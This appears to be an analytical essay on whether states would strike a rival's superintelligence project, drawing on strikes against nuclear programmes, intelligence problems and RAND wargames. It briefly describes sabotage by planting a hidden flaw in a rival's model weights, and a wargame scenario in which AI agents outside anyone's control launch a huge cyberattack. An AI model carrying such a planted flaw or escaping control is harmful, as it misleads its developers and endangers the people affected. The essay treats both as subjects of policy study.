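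It is tempting to assume that a seven-month lead would become much longer once AI systems took over AI research. Whether it would depends on what one measures. Suppose the speed of AI progress in each bloc depends only on how good its AI already is, and both follow the same path. If $x_A(t)$ and $x_B(t)$ are the abilities of their best systems in month $t$, then

$$x_B(t) = x_A(t-7).$$

Bloc B reaches each level of ability seven months after Bloc A, however fast progress becomes, but faster progress widens the difference in ability between them. If research runs ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, a seven-month lead equals almost six years of progress at today's pace.

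The delay in months matters a lot for the large military projects Pimpale has in mind. If Bloc A starts building when its AI reaches a certain level, and needs at least two years, Bloc B will have AI of that level for the last 17 months or more. Bloc A's AI will still be better throughout, so Bloc B may not be able to keep up, but it will have time to use its own AI to prepare countermeasures. For a lead to open a window sooner, it would have to work mainly through software and equipment that Bloc A already had.

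The delay could also lengthen. Pimpale suspects that AI companies are close together partly because researchers move between them and take secrets with them, and governments could stop that. The leader could also use its profits to buy more chips, or block its rival's access to them. In each case, Bloc B would no longer follow the same path. A successful theft of the leading system would shorten the delay.

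There is less agreement on whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing. Pimpale expects a "flywheel", in which better AI helps its owner build even better AI. He notes that programmers already use AI widely, and cites tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. On his figures, AI systems in 2026 had about an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a person an hour, and the length of task they can complete has been growing exponentially. He also calls the test somewhat saturated, so it may be a poor measure of the best recent systems.

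He recognises a limit too, known as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share $f$ of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

Automating 80% of the work makes research five times faster, and making it ten times faster requires automating 90%. The remaining work might consist of experiments that take a fixed time however clever the researcher is. AI could still speed up its own development, but the pace would depend on how quickly it took over the last and slowest tasks. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think full automation of AI research is the possibility most likely to upset their conclusions, and want governments to watch for it.

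None of these measures shows how much military power a lead would bring. A seven-month lead in AI models doesn't show which country's armed forces have put the models to use. A test of programming tasks doesn't measure whether a system can design a working sensor or whether a factory can produce it. Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily mean faster military construction. If design takes up 40% of a ten-year weapons programme, instant design still leaves six years of manufacturing, testing and training. The armed forces would then have to change their plans and learn to trust the new equipment, which Winter-Levy expects to take much longer than the technical breakthrough.

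## Whether an attack would stop the project

Even if Bloc B's leaders were certain that a rival's AI system would overturn the balance of power, they might have no reason to attack, because an attack might not stop the project. The earlier examples used illustrative values from 0.1 to 0.9 for $p$, the chance that an attack works. There is no public record of a state attacking another's AI project to stop it. The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes, which were also large technical projects that rivals feared before they were finished.

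### Which programmes states have attacked

After Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began to collect every known case since 1941 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered doing so but decided against it. They included the second group because a list of attacks alone can't show what makes governments hold back. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), they used the cases up to 2000 to test statistically what makes states attack or consider attacking.

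Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a history of violent conflict between the two states mattered a great deal. They estimated its effect at 2.845 on their model's scale, where zero would mean no effect, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain, with a plausible range of about 0.9 to 4.8. Fox and colleagues got the same figure in 2020 when they reran the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases or the explanation for the pattern.

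The prospect of military retaliation did not seem to deter attackers, which is the study's most awkward result for the RAND view. Fuhrmann and Kreps conclude that states will accept serious consequences if they feel threatened enough. But the study covers only targets that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. There is much less evidence on nuclear-armed targets. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's later survey of the cases, describes several governments that considered attacking such a target and only one that did. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War, and they landed far from it.

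It is hard to say how well the pattern fits the United States and China. They fought each other in Korea, but more than 70 years ago. The strikes on non-nuclear states in Fuhrmann's survey all hit countries that were not democracies. A Chinese attack on an American project would have no precedent among those strikes, because the United States is a democracy and has nuclear weapons.

Most of the attacks also took place during wars that had started for other reasons. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. An AI project might similarly be in more danger once a war over something else had begun. Delaney argues that attacks on AI infrastructure in the American homeland would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out in Taiwan.

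### How much time the attacks bought

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime strikes delayed the target's nuclear programme, but only modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were.

The Allied campaign against a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway shows how much effort it could take to disable even one site. According to Fuhrmann, the Allies believed the plant was the main chokepoint of Germany's nuclear weapons programme. A British commando raid in 1942 failed. In November 1943, bombers dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to move the heavy water and equipment out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them. The Allies could keep attacking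 because they were already at war with Germany and had nothing more to fear from provoking it.

In 1991 the United States had far better weapons and heavily damaged several Iraqi nuclear plants. Others escaped damage, partly because the Americans didn't know they existed or where they were.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also noticed that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least justification. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger will have a better legal case but will probably achieve less.

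### Iraq in 1981

Advocates of preventive attack usually cite Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Eight aircraft destroyed the reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating, and Israel lost nobody. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later claimed that the raid had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years.

Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor caused no substantial delay. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of its possible output ranged from 1 kg a year (CIA) to 8 kg a year (Israel). Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have needed between eight months and five years to make enough for one. The US Congressional Research Service thought 10 to 30 years more likely.

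Iraq would also have had to hide the work from the French technicians who were continuously at the reactor. Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods about 1,200 separate times. If France had noticed, it would probably have stopped supplying fuel. Reiter's argument depends on the inspections working, which some people doubted at the time, but Iraq would also have had to deceive France for years.

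The raid may even have brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Using Iraqi sources that became available later, Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, finds that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed. It also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a weapon. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri, quoted in the Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force*, said that before the attack "we were only dabbling". Reiter reports that Saddam Hussein had already ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but agrees that Hussein committed more resources to it after the raid.

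A strike can therefore add to the work a target has left and also make the target work faster. Suppose a programme has $W$ years of work left at its current pace, the strike adds $D$ years of work, and the target then works $k$ times as fast. The strike delays completion by

$$\frac{W + D}{k} - W,$$

which is positive only if $D > (k-1)W$. If $W = 4$ and $D = 6$, a target that doubles its effort finishes a year later than it would have, while one that triples its effort finishes eight months earlier. The danger of backlash is greatest when the programme was drifting. With 20 years of work left at the old pace, the same strike followed by a tripling of effort would bring completion forward by more than 11 years.

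Much of the disagreement about Osirak is over $W$. Barak's claim assumes that Iraq was on course for a bomb in the 1980s, and Reiter's assumes that it wasn't. The raid looks like a success if Barak is right about this and a blunder if Reiter is, and better information about the damage can't show which of them is right.

### Syria and Iran

The case is stronger that Israel's 2007 attack on Syria succeeded. Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before it began operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide what they had been, and is not known to have built another reactor. Starting again would have been hard because Syria had only one important site and relied on a foreign supplier. The civil war that began in 2011 makes it impossible to know whether Syria would eventually have tried.

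Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to carry out the attack. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush says that destroying the reactor would have been militarily straightforward but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". He and the Israeli government had much the same view of $p$, but Israel attacked because it thought it had far more to lose than the United States did if Syria got the bomb.

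Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, covertly sabotaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them and continued enriching. The sabotage did not cause a war, which is a considerable advantage over bombing, but it seems to have delayed Iran only briefly.

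In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an Israeli or American attack on Iran's nuclear programme was less likely than the press suggested, and unlikely to work. Iran had spread the programme over many sites and might have secret ones. It depended less on foreign suppliers than Iraq or Syria had, and it had enough trained people to rebuild fairly quickly. They also thought an attack was less likely because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war.

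That last condition had changed by June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Israel and Iran had fired missiles at each other's territory the year before. The attackers had excellent intelligence and control of the air, and they hit the programme's main sites, but American agencies disagreed about how long they had delayed it. A preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon said in early July that it was one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, which Iran might have moved before the attack.

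### The attack on China that never came

In the early 1960s President Kennedy feared that China would become far more aggressive once it had nuclear weapons. According to Fuhrmann, American officials considered options ranging from sabotage by agents from Taiwan to the use of tactical nuclear weapons. They decided against an attack, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than start an unprovoked attack, and China tested one the following month.

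China had no nuclear weapons, but it had an enormous army and had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea a decade earlier. An attack on a few sites could have led to another large war in Asia. This case suggests that the threat of non-nuclear retaliation can deter an attack, which fits poorly with Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistical result. The mismatch may arise because their data combine attacks that governments carried out with ones they only considered. The threat of retaliation might stop leaders from ordering an attack without stopping them from discussing one.

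India came closer to attacking than the United States did. In the 1980s, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would quite possibly have led to war. In 1994 the United States was ready to risk war over North Korea's programme, until the two governments made a deal that froze the programme. Chadefaux's model predicts this kind of bargain over power, although this one didn't last.

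Governments have mostly struck when they expected to succeed and thought the consequences would be acceptable. If they had also struck the programmes that looked harder to destroy, the average delay would almost certainly have been shorter than the "modest" one Kreps and Fuhrmann found.

### What survives a strike

The clearest difference between the more and less successful attacks is how concentrated the target was. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one facility that mattered most, while Iraq in 1991 and Iran had many, some of them hidden.

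Knowledge also matters, because bombs destroy equipment much more easily than they destroy expertise. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief that Braut-Hegghammer wrote for the journal International Security, argues that this makes advanced programmes poor targets. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly. It has also invested too much to give up easily, and some of its officials and scientists will have an interest in continuing. A country that has only begun may decide that starting again isn't worth the cost. In the formula, $D$ is smaller for an advanced programme and $k$ is probably larger. (Iraq is an exception, since its programme was at an early stage in 1981 and the raid still made it more determined.)

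According to the brief, an attack can also drive a programme into secrecy and give the rest of the world a false sense of security. The attacker then knows less about the programme, and a second attack is less likely to work than the first.

### How an AI project compares

An AI project near completion may look like an easier target than Iran's enrichment plants because it depends on large, power-hungry data centres, which supporters of MAIM regard as easy to sabotage. Iran has already attacked commercial data centres, striking Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026. Operators generally design such buildings to cope with power cuts and equipment failures, but few would survive a serious military attack.

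However, interrupting a data centre's services does not necessarily stop an AI project. The Gulf sites belonged to a commercial cloud provider, which rents out computing for many purposes, and the attacks on them provide little evidence about how quickly a developer could resume training elsewhere.

The most valuable product of an AI project, the trained model's weights, is also much easier to preserve than nuclear material. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers can copy them and keep them in several places, whereas a country has to produce every kilogram of enriched uranium separately. Developers also routinely save the partly trained model, so a failure doesn't force them to start again.

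How long an attack delays a project can depend heavily on whether a saved copy of the partly trained model survives. As a rough example, suppose a training run takes six months, and an attack after four months destroys half of the project's computing power, which the builder can't replace for a year. If the builder has a saved copy elsewhere, the last two months of work take four, and the delay is two months. If the attack destroys every copy, the builder has to start again at half speed, and the run ends 16 months after it began, ten months late.

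If the rival has a saved copy, an attack after four months would have to destroy three-quarters of its computing power to cause the six-month delay that Delaney counts as effective. An attack on the first day would need to destroy only half. As with nuclear programmes, the earlier attack would achieve more but be harder to justify, because the rival would hardly have begun.

The calculation assumes that the surviving computers can work together efficiently and that the builder can't use others. Either assumption could be wrong. Training across distant sites is harder than training in one place, which would lengthen the delay. But a country with a large AI industry has many data centres doing commercial work, and its government could shorten the delay by taking some of them over in an emergency. No country had spare commercial enrichment plants that it could take over in this way.

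Replacing the destroyed chips might be the slowest part of the recovery. Since so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a war there could cut off supplies just as both sides were attacking each other's data centres. An attack that would delay the builder by a few months in peacetime might then delay it by years. The attacker would probably face the same shortage.

The number of developers also limits what an attack can achieve. Suppose Bloc A's best company is four months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor. If Bloc B eliminated the best company, Bloc A would lose only about four months, because the competitor would reach the same point by then. To gain more time, Bloc B would have to attack the whole industry, which would be harder to present as a limited attack. A single government-run project would be more vulnerable, which supports Katzke and Futerman's worry about concentrating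 AI development for the sake of secrecy.

Know-how would survive an attack on an AI project, much as it did in Iraq. Thousands of researchers would still understand the methods, and many of the methods would exist as easily stored code. An AI project may recover even more easily than a nuclear one, because a scientist who knows how to build a centrifuge still needs specialised materials and precise manufacturing, whereas researchers who find a better algorithm can use it immediately on their remaining chips. If an attack destroyed half of the builder's computing power but its methods became twice as efficient over the following year, the remaining chips could do as much as all of them did before.

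The backlash might also differ from Iraq's after the 1981 attack. Iraq could increase its effort a lot because it had hardly been trying. AI companies in an all-out race are already working about as fast as they can, so $k$ might stay close to 1. If the attack came close to completion, there would also be little work left to speed up. But if companies had been racing for commercial reasons while their government stood aside, an attack could lead the government to treat AI as a national emergency and provide public money, priority access to electricity and fewer restrictions. American leaders who had doubted the importance of superintelligence would also learn that China thought it worth attacking over.

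### Disruption short of destruction

Delaney suggests that a saboteur might tamper with a rival's AI system, or merely claim to have done so. The builder then couldn't trust its finished system with the sensitive military tasks that a decisive advantage would depend on. This may be the most promising form of sabotage, since surviving copies of the weights wouldn't help if they all had the same hidden flaw. But its effect is hard to predict. A cautious government might spend months checking the system, while one afraid of losing the race might use it anyway, which would be bad for everyone if the tampering was real.

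A saboteur might struggle to tell whether it had succeeded. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. An attacker can inspect the damage after bombing a reactor, but after disrupting an AI project it would have to work out how much progress the project could still make with its surviving systems, copies and people.

### A delay that has to be renewed

Braut-Hegghammer accepts in the brief that strikes can gain time but asks how that time would be used. In a race, Bloc B could use it to catch up. If it was seven months behind and its attack delayed Bloc A by seven months, the two would be level. A delay too short to matter much in nuclear proliferation could therefore be valuable in AI, provided that Bloc A didn't respond by damaging Bloc B's project just as badly.

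If Bloc B wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, a single attack is very unlikely to be enough. Suppose each attack delays Bloc A by six months and carries a 10% risk of nuclear war. A five-year delay would take ten attacks, with a total risk of nuclear war of about 65%. Later attacks would probably also cause shorter delays, as Bloc A learned to hide its work and spread it across more sites.

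The Allies could keep attacking the plant in Norway, and Iraq could repeatedly bomb Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s, because they were already at war with countries that had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China would risk nuclear retaliation if they attacked each other's projects that way. A single strike would make sense mainly if Bloc B wanted to force negotiations or expected to make decisive use of the few months it gained.

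## Whether a rival could tell in time, and what leaders might do

If an attack gains only a few months, its timing matters. Bloc B would like to wait until it is fairly sure that Bloc A's project is dangerous, but it has to act before Bloc A finishes. Whether it can do both depends on how much of the project it can see.

### Visible and hidden build-ups

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat a shift in power as something a rising state chooses to bring about, whereas the attack formula took it as given. According to Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they argue that shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from a decision to build new military capabilities quickly. In the 1980s the Japanese and German economies grew fast relative to the American one, but neither country built a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States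 never considered them security threats. Iran has not been catching up economically, but nuclear weapons would transform its position.

If a state chooses the shift, a rival may be able to deter it. The argument runs as follows:

1. New weapons take years to build, and they don't protect the builder until they are ready.
2. A stronger rival that sees the work can attack before it is finished, and will do so if the shift would hurt it more than a war.
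3. The builder expects this attack, so it doesn't start.
4. The rival then has nothing to attack, and there is no war.

The commitment problem therefore causes no wars over build-ups that are fully visible and slow to pay off. If the builder can hide its work, the second step fails. Some states will try to build in secret, and some rivals will attack on suspicion, sometimes when there is nothing to find.

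The result also requires a rival that is able and willing to attack. Kocher expected that the United States could deter China from building a navy with global reach, since such a fleet would be easy to see and take decades to bring benefits. China's navy has since become the world's largest by number of ships, and the United States neither deterred this nor went to war over it. The shift was probably too slow, and a war too destructive, for a threat to be believable. A nuclear-armed country might likewise build advanced AI openly because it thinks nobody would dare to stop it.

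AI also makes economic growth harder to distinguish from military build-up. Companies usually train larger models for commercial reasons, much as Japanese companies expanded in the 1980s, but a larger model might shift power as abruptly as a nuclear weapon. Bloc B's threat can change a government's decision to build, but it is less likely to work if the government has made no such decision and is only letting its companies compete.

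### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose Bloc B thinks there is a 10% chance that Bloc A is close to finishing. Its spies then report a warning sign that appears in 80% of cases in which a rival is close and 20% of cases in which it isn't. Out of 100 cases, Bloc A is close in 10, and the sign appears in 8 of them. Bloc A isn't close in the other 90, and the sign appears in 18 of those. The sign therefore appears in 26 cases, and Bloc A is close in 8 of them, so the chance that Bloc A is close, given the sign, is about 31%.

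Whether a 31% probability justifies an attack depends on how much harm Bloc B expects from attacking. If the finished system would do Bloc B 100 units of harm, and an attack has an even chance of stopping it but brings 10 units of expected harm, including from retaliation, Bloc B gains by attacking when the probability that the project is close to finishing is above 20%. It would therefore wait until it saw the sign, then attack. More than two-thirds of such attacks would hit a project that was not close to finishing.

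If attacking costs 20, the threshold rises to 40%, and one sign is no longer enough. A second sign of the same quality would raise the estimate to 64%, but only if it was independent of the first. If two agencies were reporting the same purchase of chips, leaders who counted the reports as two signs would be far too confident.

Bloc A will also behave differently if it knows Bloc B is watching closely, as Debs and Monteiro's argument implies. In the example from the discussion of MAIM, Bloc A gained 10 from dominance, lost 3 from a failed bid and lost 1 if Bloc B attacked while it was holding back. Bloc B lost 10 if a bid succeeded and 1 if it attacked, and its attacks always worked. With those payoffs, the equilibrium changes with the quality of the warning:

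| What Bloc B sees | Bloc A makes a bid | Bloc B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% of the time | 83% of the time |
| A sign that is right 80% of the time | 2.7% | 21% |
| A sign that is right 99% of the time | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Everything | Never | Never |

Better warning makes both bids and attacks much rarer, but unless the warning is perfect, nine out of ten attacks still hit a project that was not a bid. This share does not fall because Bloc A makes fewer bids when Bloc B can see more, which offsets the improvement in the signs. It would fall if Bloc B had more to lose by attacking, because Bloc B would then demand stronger evidence.

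### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's main example is the American invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear weapons programme, and Kocher describes the war as an attempt to stop it, but no such programme existed. In Debs and Monteiro's account, uncertainty made this preventive war possible.

The political scientist David Lake objected that there was little uncertainty in Washington, because everyone in the administration was convinced Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. A reader of Kocher's essay made nearly the opposite objection, citing reports that a CIA official had told the president and his advisers in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Another reader pointed out that several senior officials had wanted to attack Iraq since the 1990s.

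These objections weaken Iraq as an example of leaders carefully weighing doubtful evidence, but they don't make it more reassuring. Suppose a leader is 90% sure that a hidden programme exists, and that a search would have an even chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the leader should still be 82% sure. It would take four independent failed searches in all to bring the figure below 50%. A government that starts with a strong suspicion can therefore stay suspicious for a long time without reasoning badly, and real leaders may also dismiss evidence they dislike.

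A state accused of hiding an AI project would have a similar problem, since it can't easily prove that none of its data centres contains a forbidden system. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so American leaders could risk acting on weaker evidence than they would need against China, provided they understood that a mistake against China would have worse consequences.

### What a rival can see of an AI project

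Under MAIM, states sabotage any rival's bid for sole AI dominance, so they must first recognise such a bid. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that they will often fail. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, when the chips were meant for a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

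Hendrycks and colleagues want monitoring to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. Arnold accepts that they recognise how hard this is, but thinks their approach relies too heavily on computing power, chips and data centres. These are easier to observe than algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data, which may matter just as much.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 90% of rivals that are close to superintelligence buy chips in large quantities, as do 70% of those that aren't, because every major economy wants chips. Seeing such purchases would raise a 10% estimate that a rival is close to only 12.5%, while seeing none would lower it to below 4%. Counting chips is therefore better for ruling countries out than for choosing among those with large AI industries. It would become less useful for ruling countries out if much smaller projects could succeed.

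Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, which its developers partly credited to better algorithms. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said the model surprised them. The episode suggests American intelligence can miss a large gain in efficiency, though missing a competitor that is catching up is a less serious failure than missing one that is about to gain a decisive lead.

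Faster research would make it harder for a rival to respond in time. Suppose Bloc B needs three months to confirm a breakthrough, two to decide what to do and one to prepare. If Bloc A's research were by then running ten times faster than today's, it would make five years of progress at today's pace in those six months. Arnold worries about even faster cases, in which a system improves enormously within days. Delaney accepts that a large algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares, but such a jump would surprise him because progress has been fairly steady.

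Arnold also expects monitoring to strain intelligence services, because at least a dozen American laboratories are developing advanced AI, some of them at several sites. China probably has the easier task for now, because security at American companies is lax, while Chinese companies have close ties to a government with much more freedom to watch for spies. However, Chinese developers increasingly release their models openly. If Arnold is right that China has the easier task, the United States is more likely to mistakenly attack a harmless Chinese project than China is to mistakenly attack a harmless American one.

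Spying on a project could provoke its builder, who has good reason to treat monitoring as theft because a spy who learns enough to judge the project may also learn enough to copy it. The builder may also spread false information to appear further behind than it is. If the rival discovered the deception, it would have reason to doubt the builder's honest reassurances too.

### No agreed threshold

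Even perfect access to a rival's laboratory might not show how close the rival was to building advanced AI. Two contributors to the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues made very different forecasts from much the same public evidence. Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. They define the technology differently, but two governments might also define it differently.

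A rival that stole all of a developer's test results could still be unsure how far the developer's system had advanced. Brundage notes that outside evaluators often get only days or weeks to examine a new model before its release, and that companies have released models with faults they could easily have found. The best systems may also be getting too capable for the METR test that Pimpale relied on.

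Governments may not even have the results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated AI crisis in which governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. If a government can't get timely information from a friendly company, it is likely to know less about a hostile one.

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report on the race to AGI, warned that there might be no distinct or observable moment when AGI arrives. He recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. Arnold also wants clear thresholds for action. If the two blocs shared a threshold, Bloc B would be less likely to attack over something Bloc A thought was harmless, but Bloc A would also know how far it could go without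 provoking an attack.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps prefers a faster and more open race because of what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", a period when governments know that something important is coming but can't judge one another's abilities, intentions or limits. Companies add to the confusion because their plans can differ from their governments'. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

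Rivals could follow each other's progress without seeing the models, through published tests, estimates of computing use and data centres' energy use. She thinks AGI, once it existed, could help leaders foresee how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

Shortening the period reduces the total danger only if haste doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. A 2% yearly chance of war adds up to about 26% over 15 years, but only about 10% over five. If the faster race raised the yearly chance to 6%, the total over five years would be about 27%, roughly the same as for the slower race. Brundage expects haste to have this kind of effect.

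Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. Debs and Monteiro's argument also supports openness, since a rival that can see a build-up needn't attack on suspicion. But Kreps assumes moderate openness, and recognises that a state might lose by revealing its progress while its rival kept quiet. She suggests that states start with small steps they can check. This seems more achievable than a treaty banning superintelligence, although a small step might reveal too little to calm a frightened government. The ambiguous period may also have no clear end if AGI has no clear moment of arrival.

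### What people do in simulated crises

Nobody has had to decide whether to attack a rival's nearly finished superintelligence, but RAND has put people in somewhat similar situations in its "Infinite Potential" exercises. Groups of 10 to 16 people meet for two hours with no preparation (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). In many sessions they play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator leads them through a crisis in two stages, and they recommend what the president should do.

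Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learned from American intelligence that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted government support.

Players had to judge whether the Chinese schedule was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations to help American developers. Their responses to the crisis depended on how large and lasting they expected the advantage of finishing first to be. Those who expected a big advantage wanted more aggressive action, fast enough to require bypassing normal government procedures. This expectation also affected how seriously players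 considered measures that would help American AI but endanger stability with China.

Players who worried more about AI safety recommended actions that might give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. In terms of the attack inequality, the players disagreed about $s$, the chance that the system would bring a decisive shift in power, and about the dangers of finishing it at all. Although nobody was testing the inequality, the result is useful because it shows that experienced people divide along these lines when they have little time.

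In four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, the players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI system. About a week later in the story, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, so a government that had already blamed a rival could have started a war over an accident.

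These exercises are a poor basis for estimating how often leaders would attack. The players advise only one country, no other team makes decisions as Chinese officials, and nobody suffers if the players are wrong. RAND designed the sessions mainly to find out what information, capabilities and plans a government would want. Girven, who works on them at RAND, calls the results part of "a growing empirical base", which is reasonable if it means evidence of how people discuss these problems.

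The number of runs is also small. If none of six groups chose a particular response, the true rate among similar groups could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. With ten groups, as in *Infinite Potential*, a report on AI-designed viruses (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), it could be as high as 26%.

Researchers can learn more from a game if they change one condition at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games held in early 2023 that randomly varied what experienced national security professionals knew about a rival's military AI. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, used a larger game in which 580 players in 115 teams faced crises between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team's nuclear command network was vulnerable to cyberattack and whether the team could exploit a weakness in its rival's network.

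Teams' confidence that they could disable the rival's network was more dangerous than fear of their own vulnerability. Confidence encouraged aggressive attacks on the rival's forces, while fear did not push teams into early nuclear use. If the same holds for AI, a leading state that trusts its new capabilities may be more dangerous than a frightened one that is falling behind. This fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a state with an AGI monopoly is more likely to attack. The comparison is limited, however, because teams worried about their computer networks were not facing the permanent loss of their country's independence.

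Writers disagree about how closely players resemble real leaders. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, argues that games reflect real behaviour better than surveys or interviews, because players compete and their choices have consequences. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action. If so, restraint in a game is stronger evidence than aggression, since players who hold back do so despite that bias.

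### The American proposal and the Chinese response

The CNAS report shows more directly what some American policy experts are considering. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He thinks the race could increase the risk of military conflict or disaster. He also argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at an acceptable cost.

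Stokes recommends a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which the United States might act to prevent a Chinese AGI, and how it might do so. He does not recommend attacking China's data centres now. At an online event about the report, he said that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which could include military strikes. He also recommends talks with China about AI and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. A country that expected to copy the system quickly would have less reason to risk an attack.

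China may not be racing in the way such plans assume. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" of Chinese AI work that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If the American government assumed that China had the same goals as American AI companies, it would start by overestimating the danger.

Global Times said that talk of using force against civilian infrastructure was indistinguishable from terrorism and that China would not let "this fantasy succeed", but it did not explain how China would respond to a strike. It barely distinguished between an option Stokes described and a policy he recommended, and it cited the think tank's close ties to the American government as a reason to take the idea seriously.

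An exercise of the kind Stokes proposes would also be an ambiguous warning sign for Chinese officials who saw the preparations. The United States would probably hold one if it was planning an attack, but it might also hold one to learn why an attack would fail.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has published a more conciliatory view. The centre accepts that no major power wants to fall behind in AI, but argues that cyberattacks, biological research and autonomous weapons create dangers no country can manage alone. It wants AI safety on the agenda of high-level talks between China and the United States. The two countries' leaders had discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

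These statements show what Chinese institutions want to tell foreign readers. They are weak evidence of what China's leaders would do if their intelligence services reported that an American company was months from superintelligence. A government planning an attack would have reason to hide it, and one that had ruled out an attack might still want to sound threatening. American officials secretly considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the public learned most of the details decades later.
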